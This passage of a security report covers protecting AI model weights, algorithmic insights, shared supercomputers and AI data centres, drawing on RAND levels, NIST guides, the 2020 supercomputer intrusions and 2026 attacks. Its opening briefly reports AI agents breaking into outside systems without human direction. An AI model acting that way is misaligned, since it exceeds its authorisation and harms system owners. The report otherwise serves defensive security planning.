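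The experts' estimates are also from 2024. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks as likely to change very rapidly. In July 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems without human direction, as in the Modal case, so $10,000 probably buys a more capable attack than it did in 2024.

### What each security level requires

RAND matches each security level to a category of attacker, so a system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, and so on up to SL5 and OC5. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. The researchers assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the attack it protects against, then adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation.

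A company can mostly reach SL1 by using modern products and a reputable cloud provider with sensible settings. Staff log in with more than a password, the company installs updates fairly regularly, and the system records who has had access to sensitive files. According to RAND, this reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2 the company does the same things thoroughly. It keeps the weights on a limited number of monitored servers and never on laptops, encrypts them whenever they move, guards the data centre and pays outsiders to look for flaws. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

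At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Employees can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, and sensitive access needs approval from more than one person. An elite outside team with access to the design and the code tests the defenses by trying to break in. The company also checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on reducing the number to the low tens.

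At SL4 the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It isolates the stored weights, enforces egress limits in hardware and uses trusted execution environments to protect the weights while the model runs. It also vets its investors and tests its defences by trying to smuggle the weights out. These measures make everyday work noticeably slower and less convenient.

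SL5 requires the weights to be completely isolated from outside networks, except for the copies in production use. Nobody may go near the weights unsupervised, and all hardware and software must come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3 and four for SL4. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

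Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An owner choosing SL4 is therefore relying on much more disputed advice than one choosing SL2.

### Buildings and chips for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the top security level, SL5, into specifications. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Version 0.1 contains about 40 controls in ten families, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could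 reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The standard allows staff to store or process protected information only in Red Zones. Black Zones have no network path to that information, even if they are in the same building. The Red Zones contain an isolated network, which includes the Weight Enclaves, the only systems with direct access to the protected models. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the isolated network, but code can't run in an enclave until it has been tested and digitally signed.

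A Red Zone needs walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous barrier, with shielding to block radio signals and no windows unless safety rules require them. Wireless devices are banned. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Converting an ordinary data centre to this design would mean rebuilding much of it.

Developing suitable chips may take longer than constructing the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or has physical possession of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and manufacturers' threat models leave out physical attacks. The standard therefore calls for developers to approach manufacturers while a new chip is still being designed.

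The isolated network has no outside connections, so a developer can't serve customers from it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, where internal use may be worth more than sales. A developer that also sold access to the same model would need a second copy on a connected system. A spy would presumably go after that copy. RAND already lists targeting less secure copies as an attack, with a score of 5 for both kinds of state operation.

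The draft leaves several questions open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a capable adversary has poisoned. Long-distance links between enclaves may be impossible to secure. Operators would then have to move large amounts of data on encrypted disks, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

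### Knowledge that leaks through people

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method or a way to clean data. Someone who steals a model's weights gets only part of this knowledge.

These insights can be worth a great deal. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a given standard about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A rival that stole a year's worth of insights could do a $300 million training run for about $106 million, and might also save on later models. It would still need the $106 million, so insights are less useful than weights to a thief who can't afford to train anything.

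Insights are harder to contain than model weights, which fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers. Insights are spread over code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and a limit on outbound data won't stop an idea that fits in a sentence. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even something as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

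The list has 44 attacks, including six that RAND's earlier work did not cover. The additions include exploiting former employees, coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. Experts thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit former employees and exposed passwords, because those attacks depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

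The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2 of five, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 4 adds strict rules on international travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. At level 5, nobody works remotely and some employees may live on site. A developer doesn't need the same level for everything, and could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

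These recommendations draw on only 20 experts, who took part in a workshop in May 2025 or contributed separately. They gave yes-or-no judgements, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale, so a high score may reflect how many experts agreed rather than how likely an attack is to succeed. The experts' views also varied with professional background. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought shielded rooms and similar measures were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

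### Thefts and leaks on the public record

RAND mentions two leaks of powerful models. In early 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had voluntarily shared the weights, so the leaks did not require a zero-day exploit.

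As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights, though they presumably didn't count leaks like these. The closest later case is probably the first Fireworks break-in, but the company mentioned only "incomplete models", so it isn't clear that the intruders copied any weights. They did reach models through a hosting company, a route that an owner could miss if it considered only its own servers.

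This record is short compared with the list of 38 attacks, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. They estimated what would happen if somebody tried, and criminals may not have tried very hard, since stolen accounts are easier to sell than model weights. The lack of known thefts is also better evidence about criminals than about states. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or blackmail the developer, which would attract attention, while a state would keep the theft quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

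Suppose an owner starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that criminals have stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have come to light 80% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to:

0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Suppose the starting estimate for states is also 30%, but a theft would have come to light only 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 28%, so the owner has learned almost nothing.

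### What developers promise and what the law requires

Several developers publish policies that tie security to how dangerous a model might be. In 2024 RAND found that these policies often specified which attackers a model should be safe from but included no concrete plan for stopping them. The policies have since become more specific. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its more powerful models was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year recommended security roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model could do.

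These policies are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. The Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The SL5 Standard lists security executives from both companies in its acknowledgements, but Thiergart and colleagues say this doesn't mean the executives endorse all of it. Being listed also doesn't commit their employers to building Red Zones.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on, but doesn't specify which attackers that covers. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for developers to name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. That is close to OC3, but the code doesn't require developers to meet any particular RAND level. California's SB 53 requires large developers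 to publish how they protect unreleased weights, also without setting a level.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer has kept its promises. RAND concludes from case studies of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries that a working compliance regime needs capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. A requirement to provide "adequate" security is not very clear, and inspectors can't check it consistently until somebody decides which attackers it covers.

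### Whether it is worth defending against a state

If a determined state can get into anything, a developer might reasonably ask why it should pay for more than SL3. Some of the experts RAND consulted shared this doubt, and RAND's report lists US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended victims of past breaches.

Even the strongest states have limited resources, however. RAND estimates that each can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. If a developer's defences can defeat OC4 operations, a state that wants the model has to use one of its few OC5 operations and give up another target.

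Delay also helps against thieves who want money. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cut a stolen model's value to a rival by three-quarters. Delay helps less against a state that wants the model for military or intelligence purposes.

A state's ability to try again is a harder problem. If better security cuts the chance that one operation succeeds from 50% to 10%, the chance of at least one theft over ten independent attempts falls only from 99.9% to 65%. If a theft would do $2 billion of damage, that reduction is still worth about $700 million, but construction and slower research could easily cost a developer much of that.

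Detecting failed attempts makes the defence more valuable. If the developer catches an intruder, the intruder may lose a zero-day he was counting on for other operations, and the developer learns where to look next time. The ten attempts are then no longer independent, and later ones should be less likely to succeed. A developer that plans for states should therefore spend some of its budget on detecting intruders, even if it believes it is very good at keeping them out.

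Most owners don't need to go this far. A university that runs public models on ordinary research data can usually plan for OC2 and for misuse by its own account holders. A company with valuable weights of its own has reason to plan for OC3, because that category includes the employees who handle the weights. The developer of a leading closed model should plan for OC4. If it expects to need SL5, it has to start work on the buildings and chips years before it has a model that would attract an OC5 operation.

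## Securing shared supercomputers

A research supercomputer has to run programs written by users from many institutions, so its owner can't protect it by allowing only approved software. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) note in *High-Performance Computing Security*, NIST guide SP 800-223, that researchers regularly rewrite their programs and generally care more about fixing slow code than finding security flaws.

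Sites buy supercomputers for speed, so anything that slows them down is unpopular. Most sites spend their money on computing power rather than security tools, and many route large data transfers around the usual firewall because it would slow the transfers down.

Updates are difficult too. James Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, led its response to an intrusion in 2020. He explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) that staff had to let running jobs finish before they could update the machine. A job could last a week, so they updated it only once a year. Staff can sometimes avoid the wait by disabling the vulnerable part of the system, as Penn State's did in May 2026, but this works only if nobody needs that part.

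Administrators also have to trust users to look after their credentials. Researchers log in with SSH, a standard program for controlling a remote computer, and many use a pair of keys instead of a password. The supercomputer stores the public key, and the user keeps the private one in a file. Users are supposed to protect that file with a passphrase, but they can leave the passphrase blank, and administrators have no way to check. Serious users get accounts on as many supercomputers as they can, so one careless user can endanger several centres.

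### Four zones and their weak points

SP 800-223 sets out what each of a supercomputer's four zones does and what threatens it.

| Zone | What it does | Who can reach it | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Checks users' identities, accepts jobs, moves data in and out | All users, over outside networks | Guessed passwords, hijacked sessions, floods of traffic, malicious downloads |
| Management | Configures the machines, schedules jobs, collects logs | Administrators | Intruders gaining administrators' powers; flaws in management software |
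| Computing | Runs the jobs | Users, on the machines the scheduler gives them | Users spying on each other, data left behind in GPUs, faulty or abusive programs |
| Storage | Holds users' data and results | Administrators directly; users through the other zones | Deleted, altered or leaked files, ransomware, disk failures |

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, so a remote intruder normally has to start there. It is also the easiest zone to defend, because its servers work much like an ordinary company's and ordinary security products suit them.

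The zones are much less effective against an intruder who has gained root (full control of a machine's operating system). Guo and colleagues warn that root on one computing node can amount to root on all of them, depending on how the site has set them up. Shared file systems have a similar weakness because the computer that connects to one usually decides which users may read which files. An intruder with root on that computer may be able to read or change everyone's files.

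Design choices made for speed also weaken security in the computing zone. Nodes often read and write each other's memory directly, which bypasses the operating system and its security checks. Because supercomputers hold so much data, many sites don't back up users' files by default. After an attack, a university can buy more computing time but may be unable to recover a deleted dataset.

The guide's main structural advice is to build several separate networks. Administrators control the machines over a network that ordinary users can't reach, and jobs exchange data over another.

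### Adjusting the rules for speed

NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), or SP 800-234, adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to supercomputers. NIST finalised it on 4 May 2026, a year after the first draft. In that draft, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) list 288 controls, nearly all from NIST's standard set for moderate-impact systems, and add advice for supercomputers to 60 of them. The final version also tailors 60 controls.

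Logging, for example, can slow the system down, because thousands of nodes working on the same job may all record the same event. The draft recommends removing duplicates and keeping the most detailed records in the management zone, followed by the access zone. The computing zone has the lowest priority, so an intruder who stays there may leave little evidence.

Regularly scanning petabytes of files for malware would take too long, and several nodes might end up scanning the same shared files. If a site has many identical nodes, the draft allows it to scan just one of them for vulnerabilities.

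The draft also requires users to log in with more than one proof of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone. Once logged in, they can move between nodes without proving their identity again. Sites often let a login last indefinitely, because logging people out can interrupt their work.

The draft recommends that sites clear each user's data from a GPU before assigning the GPU to someone else, even though this takes time that could be used to run another job.

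These compromises are sensible for most research, but several are safe only if the person logged in is the authorized user. In May 2020, intruders did a lot of damage when that was not the case.

### The intrusions of May 2020

ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, went out of service on 11 May after an intrusion. Its manufacturer, Cray, had alerted the operators after recognising traces of an attack that another site had warned it about. The *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) describes the intrusion as part of a major problem across academic computing in Europe.

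Over the following days, centres in Germany and Switzerland also reported incidents. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, three machines at Jülich and several others. The Spanish national cybersecurity institute INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) puts the total at nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres. Counts vary, partly because some centres took several machines offline, and an outage didn't always mean a break-in. Isambard, a regional machine in the UK, went offline although its staff had found no evidence of an intrusion.

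The intruders used stolen SSH credentials. The security team at EGI, which coordinates research computing across Europe, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another", as Infosecurity Magazine reported. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* traces the credentials to university staff in Canada, China and Poland. According to Cado Security, a British firm that analysed the attacks, the intruders logged in through networks they had compromised, one in Poland and two in China. These logins therefore don't show where the intruders themselves were.

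SSH made it easier for attackers to move between centres. It keeps a list of the other systems a user has connected to, and often the settings for reaching them. Davenport describes these files as exactly what an attacker would want. Anyone who took over an account could see where its owner might have other accounts, and an unprotected private key could then let them log in to those accounts.

On some machines, the intruders also gained root access. Helling (2020), a scientist in Munich, searched a server and found two hidden files in a folder for font settings. One gave root access to anyone who ran it, and the other was probably a tool for altering logs. Both had the same April 2018 date as a legitimate file in the folder, so the intruders had probably faked the dates.

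The files showed that somebody had gained root but not how, because installing the first file already required root. Six years later, Davenport said that people without access to classified information still didn't know how the intruders had done it. He thinks they used a zero-day, in which case even prompt updates wouldn't have stopped them.

### Nine days at Bath

The University of Bath's supercomputer, Balena, had about 400 users and 3,000 processor cores, compared with ARCHER's 120,000 cores. The university had no written plan for responding to security incidents on it.

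At 23:23 on Monday 11 May, Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded a warning about ARCHER. The subject line was vague, and a response team didn't form until 13:36 the next day. That afternoon the team found an account that linked Balena to the attacks. They saw no sign that anyone had gained root access, but at 18:07 Davenport authorised them to block outgoing connections to stop any intruder from using Balena to reach other centres.

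The administrator concluded on Wednesday afternoon that Balena had been compromised, and told users at 15:27 that it was offline. This was 40 hours after the manager's email. Meanwhile, spam filters had been catching the team's messages about the incident.

The team then had to decide whose passwords to reset. Each Bath account used the same password for almost everything, including the online exams due to start the following Monday. Standard practice would have been to reset all 25,000 accounts. Davenport limited the reset to people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May, and accepted some risk that the intruders had captured a password elsewhere. The team had no evidence that anyone had recorded passwords on Balena, but couldn't rule it out.

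By 20 May they still didn't know how the intruders had gained root. A newer version of the operating system might have had the same flaw, so they decided to update the existing version instead. Balena returned to service on the afternoon of 22 May, almost exactly nine days after going offline.

Davenport doesn't give the cost in money, but by a rough estimate, idle hardware was the smallest part of the loss. Balena had cost £1.2 million, which spread over five years is about £660 a day, or £5,900 for the outage. If four people worked on the response for eight working days at £300 a day each, their time cost £9,600. If one user in ten lost two days of work worth £200 a day, that adds £16,000.

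The same calculation for ARCHER, which cost £43 million, gives £236,000 for ten days of machine time. The real loss may have been much smaller, because queued jobs could still run for a while after users lost access. Simpson and colleagues report that ARCHER was 80% busy in May, down from 83% in April. Ten idle days would have limited May's usage to 68%, so either ARCHER did a lot of work during the outage or the 80% figure excludes the downtime.

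After the attack, all ARCHER users had to reset their passwords and upload new SSH keys. Self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, then fell to 1,633 in June. Staff also had to replace administrators' credentials, restore some file systems to their state before the attack and search others for compromised files.

Davenport was particularly critical of how centres shared information. The warning went from Jülich to Cray's German staff, then to Cray's British staff, before it reached ARCHER. Regional centres in the UK kept details to themselves, and universities without a connection to one were much worse off than Bath. A centre can reduce this problem cheaply by agreeing in advance whom it will warn and making sure the warnings get through.

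### What the intruders were after

There is evidence of cryptocurrency mining in only some of the attacks, although many reports described the whole series that way. EGI (2020) confirmed that mining software had affected facilities "in some instances". In one case, according to Computing, the intruders had set the software to run only at night to avoid being noticed.

A University of Edinburgh spokesman called reports of cryptocurrency mining on ARCHER "incorrect" and said the university had no evidence that the incident had affected research or personal data, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Switzerland's national supercomputing centre said the background to the attack on its systems was unclear.

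The same people may not have carried out all the attacks. SecurityWeek reported that EGI's security team described two incidents that "may or may not be correlated". Cado linked the British attacks to one of them because the intruders had used the same two hidden files. That is good evidence of shared tools, but different groups can use the same tools.

Davenport and some of his colleagues suspected that the mining was camouflage for something else, but it is unclear whether they were right. Their suspicion is supported by the fact that someone with a stolen account could have submitted mining jobs without gaining root, although root would have made the jobs easier to hide. But free computing would be enough of a motive for an ordinary criminal, since mining earns little when the miner has to pay for the hardware.

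It is also unclear whether the intruders stole any data. On 19 May Davenport told the university's management that he had no evidence either way. The intruders had a tool for altering the logs, so they could have removed any trace of a theft. The owner of a similar machine should therefore plan for theft as well as mining, since an intruder with root access can do both.

### Multi-factor login and its cost to researchers

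When ARCHER returned to service, users needed both a password and an SSH key. A stolen key was no longer enough to log in, so an intruder couldn't move between centres as easily. But an intruder who controlled the computer where a user typed the password might capture both. A one-time code is harder to exploit because it soon expires.

American supercomputing centres already used multi-factor login widely, but some British researchers were not keen on it. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record a discussion among research software engineers on 26 May 2020 about whether it was "overkill" and might stymie research. The argument in favour was that so many researchers had accounts at several centres.

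A person who logs in ten times a day and takes 15 seconds to enter a code each time would spend only two and a half minutes a day on it. Automated work is much harder to accommodate, because a program that submits jobs and collects results all night may connect hundreds of times with nobody there to enter a code.

The engineers considered several ways around this. A user can log in once and send later connections through the one already open. A centre can host the automation software inside its own security perimeter, or issue certificates that let a program connect for a limited time. All of these keep some of the convenience that made SSH keys popular, but also some of the risk. For example, someone who takes over a laptop with an open connection may be able to use that connection without a code.

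Multi-factor login also doesn't stop a legitimate user from exploiting a flaw to gain root. HPCwire (2023) reports that attendees at a 2022 workshop on supercomputer security regarded two-factor login as only a start. Bath's next supercomputer had duplicate login nodes, which let staff update one while users worked on the other. ARCHER's operators began asking users to confirm their details every year, partly to find and close abandoned accounts.

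One of Bath's most useful precautions, in place before the attack, was the university's rule against sensitive data on Balena. This presumably helped the IT security manager confirm by Wednesday morning that Bath didn't have to notify the data protection regulator. A rule like this doesn't slow the system down, and it still works after an intruder has gained root.

### When a shared machine trains AI models

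A centre that trains a valuable private model can't follow Bath's rule, because the model's weights have to be on the machine. NIST now lists protecting AI models among the reasons for securing supercomputers. It also reports that Isambard-AI, one of the UK's most powerful AI supercomputers, followed its guidance in SP 800-223. A separate NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers purpose-built AI data centres.

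Root access is more dangerous when the weights are on shared storage. Even SL2 limits the weights to a few monitored servers, which fits poorly with a file system that thousands of nodes can read. A centre could give the model its own storage and nodes, but it would lose some of the efficiency of sharing a machine.

Theft of weights is also difficult to detect. A terabyte of outgoing data would look suspicious on a company network, but supercomputer users regularly transfer results of that size. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, a terabyte takes 80 seconds. The draft of SP 800-234 warns that supercomputers' data flows can overwhelm standard monitoring tools. Limiting outgoing data across the whole centre would also delay legitimate users, such as climate scientists, so it would make more sense to limit only data leaving the storage that holds the weights.

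Updates may be easier than they were at Bath because training runs regularly save their state. Staff can stop a run to install an urgent fix without losing much work, if the researchers agree.

Connections between centres matter more as governments link their machines. The US government is connecting 17 national laboratories in a single scientific computing platform and inviting private companies to take part. SamSearch's *NIST Introduces Cybersecurity Framework for High-Performance Computing* quotes Ian Lee, who co-wrote SP 800-234 and argues that this makes the lack of security standards more serious. Lee works for the contractor ShorePoint and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the 2020 attacks support his point, because the intruders moved between centres that had little in common except their users.

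If each of the 17 laboratories had an independent 5% chance of losing a user's credentials in a given year, and each accepted logins from all the others, an intruder would have about a 58% chance of getting into the whole network.

Multi-factor login would lower the 5%, but the laboratories can also limit what an attacker can reach with one stolen login. The draft of SP 800-234 allows a site to ask for multi-factor login again before a user enters a particular zone. A laboratory could do this for users who want to access private weights and leave access unchanged for everyone else.

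## Securing dedicated AI data centres

A company that builds a data centre for its own models avoids the hardest problem of securing a shared supercomputer, because outsiders don't normally run their own programs in the data centre. Its engineers can decide what software each server runs and treat anything else as suspicious. But the data centre holds much more valuable models than most university machines do, and if it serves customers, it has to process requests from strangers.

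### How an AI data centre differs from a supercomputer

In their draft, NIST SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson describe how each of the four zones differs from its counterpart in a supercomputer.

In the computing zone, fast networks connect tens of thousands of accelerators so they can work as one machine. Scientific simulations usually need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but AI chips increasingly use 16 or 8 bits. Developers use fewer bits for speed, but this also makes a model smaller and therefore quicker to steal.

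The access zone changes the most, because it contains the gateway for customers' requests. Besides choosing a server for each request, the gateway counts tokens, limits how fast each customer can send requests and filters content. An ordinary web service can reject many bad requests because they have the wrong form, but a prompt can be almost any text. Guo and Tomlinson therefore want operators to log prompts and answers, and to have an AI system check prompts before the main model sees them. The logs help catch attackers, but they are also another store of private conversations that a thief could steal.

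AI data centres constantly take in data from outside. Developers collect training material, and a model answering a question may look things up in a customer's documents or a live database. A physicist using a supercomputer may also load large datasets but usually knows which instrument produced them, whereas an AI developer may have billions of documents from strangers, any of whom could have planted something harmful.

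Securing a dedicated AI data centre requires more monitoring than a supercomputer usually has. The operator should record who used which data and model version, and a person should approve each new model before customers get it. NIST's supercomputer guidance gives logs from the computing zone the lowest priority, a compromise that is harder to justify when the accelerators' memory contains a secret model.

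Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, although they describe some threats from suppliers and insiders. NIST plans to cover the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff separately. Guo and Tomlinson published the draft on 27 July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September. No later version had appeared by early December.

The draft is voluntary, but lawyers at the firm Wiley expect it to have wider effects. In Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, they point out that earlier NIST publications became requirements for government contractors, and that the draft puts more of the work on data centre operators than on tenants or model owners.

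Other organisations have started filling the same gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for places where the assumptions behind widely used security standards don't suit AI. It focuses on weight theft, sabotaged training and attacks on firmware. In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published requirements for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the requirements include isolating users who share an accelerator, keeping a verifiable record of how a model was trained, and being able to resume training after a cyberattack.

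### Attacks beneath the operating system

Every server contains firmware, software that starts before the operating system and controls the hardware. The main board, network cards, storage controllers and accelerators each have their own. Guo and Tomlinson consider firmware tampering one of the most significant threats to an AI data centre, because an intruder who controls the firmware can get around many of the security tools that run on top of it.

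The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small processor on a server's main board with its own connection to the management network. Administrators use it to restart the server, check its temperature or install firmware remotely, even when the operating system has crashed. An intruder who takes over a BMC can do the same. Researchers have found BMCs that leaked credentials, gave outsiders full remote access, or provided a route into the server's main system.

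The intruder could then alter the UEFI, the firmware that prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. Malicious code there can survive an operating system wipe, a new hard drive and a factory reset. Planting it requires full access to the server, which an attacker could get through the BMC or by renting an entire physical machine from a cloud provider.

This makes recovery much harder than it was at Bath, where staff updated the operating system and had the supercomputer running again after nine days. If the intruders had altered the firmware, they could have kept their access after the update.

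Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, and technicians must reprogram each main board by hand because they can't trust the firmware to replace itself. At an hour per server, 50 technicians working eight hours a day would need about 31 days. If the servers come back at a steady rate, the site would lose half its accelerator-hours over that period, worth about $103 million at the neocloud price of $2.74 an hour.

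The main technical defence is a hardware root of trust, a component that checks the firmware before it runs. The firmware then checks the operating system, and so on up the software stack. ETSI requires platforms to support this kind of secure boot and prohibits remote logins to root accounts. Secure boot can show that the manufacturer approved the firmware, but not that it is free of mistakes, so operators still need to install updates. They should also keep the BMCs on a network that customers' requests and training jobs can't reach, since fixing the network costs much less than fixing 12,500 main boards.

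### Suppliers and imported code

A root of trust also depends on the company that made it. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, because strong demand has pushed manufacturers to release products quickly. Thousands of identical servers are easier to manage, but the same corrupt component could be in all of them.

There is more public evidence of attacks through software. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code shared on Hugging Face and GitHub. Developers also import datasets and trained models, which are harder to inspect than code because nobody can read through a trillion weights for signs of tampering.

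Hardware cases are less clear. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists a 2018 attack on the server maker Supermicro as a known incident, but the companies involved denied that it had happened. The paper also describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres. The attackers reached Bender's financial records, which is far from controlling a customer's electricity.

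A developer can reduce the software risk by keeping its own reviewed copies of outside code instead of automatically installing the latest version. This takes staff time and delays all updates, including security fixes. The most useful hardware checks come before purchase. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises developers to find out where equipment was made and who will be able to see or control it once it is running.

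### Training one model at several sites

The largest training runs can need more electricity than one site can supply, so some developers spread them over several. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so the sites can train a model together almost as if they were one building.

The cables leave the guarded sites and may run for hundreds of kilometres. An attacker could try to read or alter the traffic. Much of it consists of updates to the model's weights, so an attacker who read enough of it might be able to reconstruct the model. Encryption makes this much harder, unless the attacker has already compromised the equipment at either end.

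These links also make it harder to limit outgoing data. The sites must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so a cap at each site low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also stop training. The developer has to treat all the sites as a single protected area and cap only the data leaving that area. An intruder can then move the weights from the best-guarded site to the worst without reaching the cap, so every site needs the same level of protection.

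### Sabotage without entering the building

A saboteur may want to ruin a model rather than copy it, and the damage can be mistaken for a hardware fault. Guo and Tomlinson warn of silent data corruption, in which a processor miscalculates without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests, so an operator who finds strange results will reasonably suspect the hardware first.

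The cost of sabotage to a training run depends on how long it goes unnoticed, because any copy of the run saved after the sabotage began may contain the damage. With 100,000 accelerators at $2.74 an hour each, each day of lost training costs about $6.6 million. Ten unnoticed days would cost about $66 million, even if the developer can identify a clean earlier copy. Newer recovery methods repeat only the part of a calculation that failed, but they help only when somebody notices the failure.

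Attackers can also target the cooling system. Computers control the chillers and fans, and suppliers can often access these computers remotely. According to Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks*, tampering with them could force a shutdown or make the GPUs overheat. WilmerHale cites a similar attack in October 2026, when attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, so the shops had to throw away stock.

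A site can protect itself by keeping these controls off its office network and giving the hardware its own temperature cut-off. The cut-off saves the chips but interrupts the service, so a saboteur who only wants an outage may still succeed.

### Physical attacks in 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) lists guards, fences, cameras and alarms among Amazon's precautions, all meant to keep out intruders. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage.

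Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one fails, the others can take over. This works well for a fire or a power cut, but in Bahrain a second zone went down in April and took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that on 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups if they had them.

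A model's weights are easy to back up, since a terabyte fits on one disk. The backup should be outside the region, because a war can reach every zone within 100 kilometres. A backup also gives thieves another copy to steal. Encrypting it and storing the key elsewhere removes most of that risk, but the developer then has to make sure that a missile that hits the data centre can't also destroy the only key.

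Replacing the accelerators is much harder. A chat service can send its users' requests to another region, but a training run may need tens of thousands of connected chips, and few companies have that many spare. Renting them may not be possible either, since on-demand H100s were sold out when Amazon's Bahrain region went offline.

The Gulf strikes hit ordinary cloud facilities, but a later attack reached AI hardware more directly. On 8 October, a Ukrainian drone strike started a fire at a data centre in Sasovo belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, and operations there stopped. The site housed two of Yandex's AI supercomputers, according to a Reuters report cited in Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*.

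AI data centres are tempting targets because they are large and expensive. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article, gives a cost estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Officials in the UAE have suggested building data centres underground or placing drone defences nearby.

Location may matter more than either. Suppose a one-gigawatt site has a 2% chance each year of an attack that destroys a tenth of it. The expected loss is:

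0.02 × 0.1 × $50 billion = $100 million a year

In a location with a hundredth of the risk, the same data centre would lose an average of $1 million a year. The owner can compare the difference in losses with its savings on land and electricity in the riskier location.

Attacks can also happen far from any war. A 23-year-old man is due to stand trial in March 2027 over an explosion at a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies several data centres. Prosecutors say he broke in on 21 June 2026, burned himself while attaching a device to a circuit breaker, and called the emergency services. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) puts the damage at $150,000. The substation belongs to a power company, so the data centres' guards and fences would not have protected it.

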